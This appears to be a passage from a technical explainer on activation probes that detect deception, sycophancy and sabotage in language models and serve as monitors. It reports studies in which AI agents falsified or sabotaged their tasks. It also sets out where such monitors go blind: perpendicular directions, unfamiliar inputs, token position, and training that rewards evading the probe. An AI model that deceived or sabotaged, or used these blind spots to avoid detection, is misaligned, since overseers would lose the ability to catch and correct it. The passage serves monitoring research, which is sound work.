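For deception and recognizing high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detection and the difference of means was better at steering. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), the reverse was true. The best layer for steering could also be much earlier than the best layer for detection. The two sets of results are compatible, because behaviors that are easy to detect may be easier to steer in general even if the best detector for a given behavior isn't its best steering vector.

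Success also depends on what one measures. Bajwa and Poesio tested whether steering changed how the model perceived a text and whether it changed the model's own behavior, and the two measures sometimes gave contradictory results.

All these tests used simpler vectors than those from an RFM. Beaglehole's team found directions that were useful for both detection and steering, but they call the link between the two a fundamental open question. Their preprint includes a diagram of two easily separated groups in which the direction that separates the groups differs from the direction that shifts one into the other.

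### Four claims about a detector

A good detection score can lead people to make any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Practical check |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable here | Accuracy on held-out prompts that clearly exceeds simple controls | Compare with word counts and with a probe trained on random labels |
| The detector works on new data | Error rates at a fixed threshold on data from the intended setting | Leave a whole dataset, writing style or type of misuse out of training |
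| The model uses this direction | A change in normal behavior after an intervention on the direction | Replace the component along it with one from a prompt that lacks the concept, and compare with random directions |
| A quiet detector means the concept is absent | A low miss rate for every form the concept is likely to take | Insert known cases, including attempts to evade the detector, and count the misses |

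Most of the RFM results support the first claim. The transfer task gives some support to the second for one change of data, and steering gives limited support to the third. *AgentDecept* shows that evidence for one claim may not support another. It ran a GLM model on records of what agents using Google's Gemini had done, and trained probes on GLM's activations. The probes could detect falsification in Gemini's behavior, but they could not show what happened inside Gemini when it falsified something.

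The fourth claim is the hardest to support. Let $t$ be the share of real cases that a detector catches and $q$ its false-positive rate. When the detector stays quiet, the odds that the concept is present change as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-t}{1-q}$$

Suppose a response has a 10% chance of being deceptive. The best of Bajwa and Poesio's probes caught 7.5% of deceptive responses on unfamiliar data, at a 1% false-positive rate. If a detector with those rates does not flag the response, the chance that it is deceptive falls only to 9.4%. With a detector that caught 95% at the same false-positive rate, the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

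It takes many positive examples to show that a detector misses few cases. If a detector catches all 50 examples in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 examples without a miss, and the result applies only to cases like those in the test.

RFM detectors could also miss a new form of a concept. If a detector keeps only the top six eigenvectors at a layer with 4,096 entries, a change along any of the 4,090 directions perpendicular to them has no effect on its score at that layer. The new form could appear mainly along those directions.

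A kernel probe can also give a low score because an input is unfamiliar, since each training point's influence fades with distance. A Laplace kernel of width $L$ falls to 0.007 at a weighted distance of $5L$. With labels of 0 and 1 and no constant term, a probe therefore gives scores near zero far from its training data, and zero is also the label for "absent". A monitor could reduce this problem by reporting the largest kernel value along with the score, so that users can tell an absent concept from an unfamiliar input. But the weighted distance ignores directions with no gradient energy, so a check with ordinary distance is also necessary.

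A detector can also miss a concept because of which token it reads. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to identify which answer a hint had suggested. The probes were accurate at the beginning of the model's reasoning, close to chance in the middle, and accurate again near the end. Someone who checked only the middle might conclude that the hint no longer mattered, although the model could still access it in the prompt.

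### Using a monitor that does not explain the model

A detector can be useful without supporting all four claims. If it catches enough real cases with few enough false alarms in the setting where people use it, it doesn't matter for detection whether the model uses the same direction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* similarly argues that probes for deceptive instructions can't confirm that an answer is false but may still indicate that a model is operating under instructions to deceive.

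The best recent results for probes come from *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trained probes to recognize falsehoods and tested them on AI agents that sabotaged their tasks. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3 did. It also beat both the agent's monitoring of its own work and the agent's answers when asked. The lead over Kimi K3 was largest, at 25 to 28 percentage points, when the agent was a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. These were not RFM probes, but the results show that detectors reading activations can beat a capable language model at the low false-positive rates that monitoring requires.

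Probes also take little computation, because the model has already produced the activations. Bajwa and Poesio cite earlier work in which a probe for high-stakes conversations rivaled specially trained language-model monitors while using up to a million times less computation. A company could run such a probe on every conversation and send only the flagged ones, say 2%, to a slower, more accurate monitor. The second monitor couldn't catch cases the probe missed, so the company should also send it a random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate the miss rate.

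The right threshold depends on how common the problem is. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves misuse, and a probe catches half of those conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. Among 100,000 conversations, it will catch 50 real cases and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 21 will be correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to an automatic second check, but not if it closes a user's account.

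Error rates can also change after deployment. Users may find new ways to phrase requests, and a probe fitted to one version of a model may not suit the next, because training changes the activations. Developers might also train a model in a way that rewards it for not triggering the probe. In each case, the old test results could remain excellent while the monitor misses more cases, so its operators need to keep testing it on new labeled cases.
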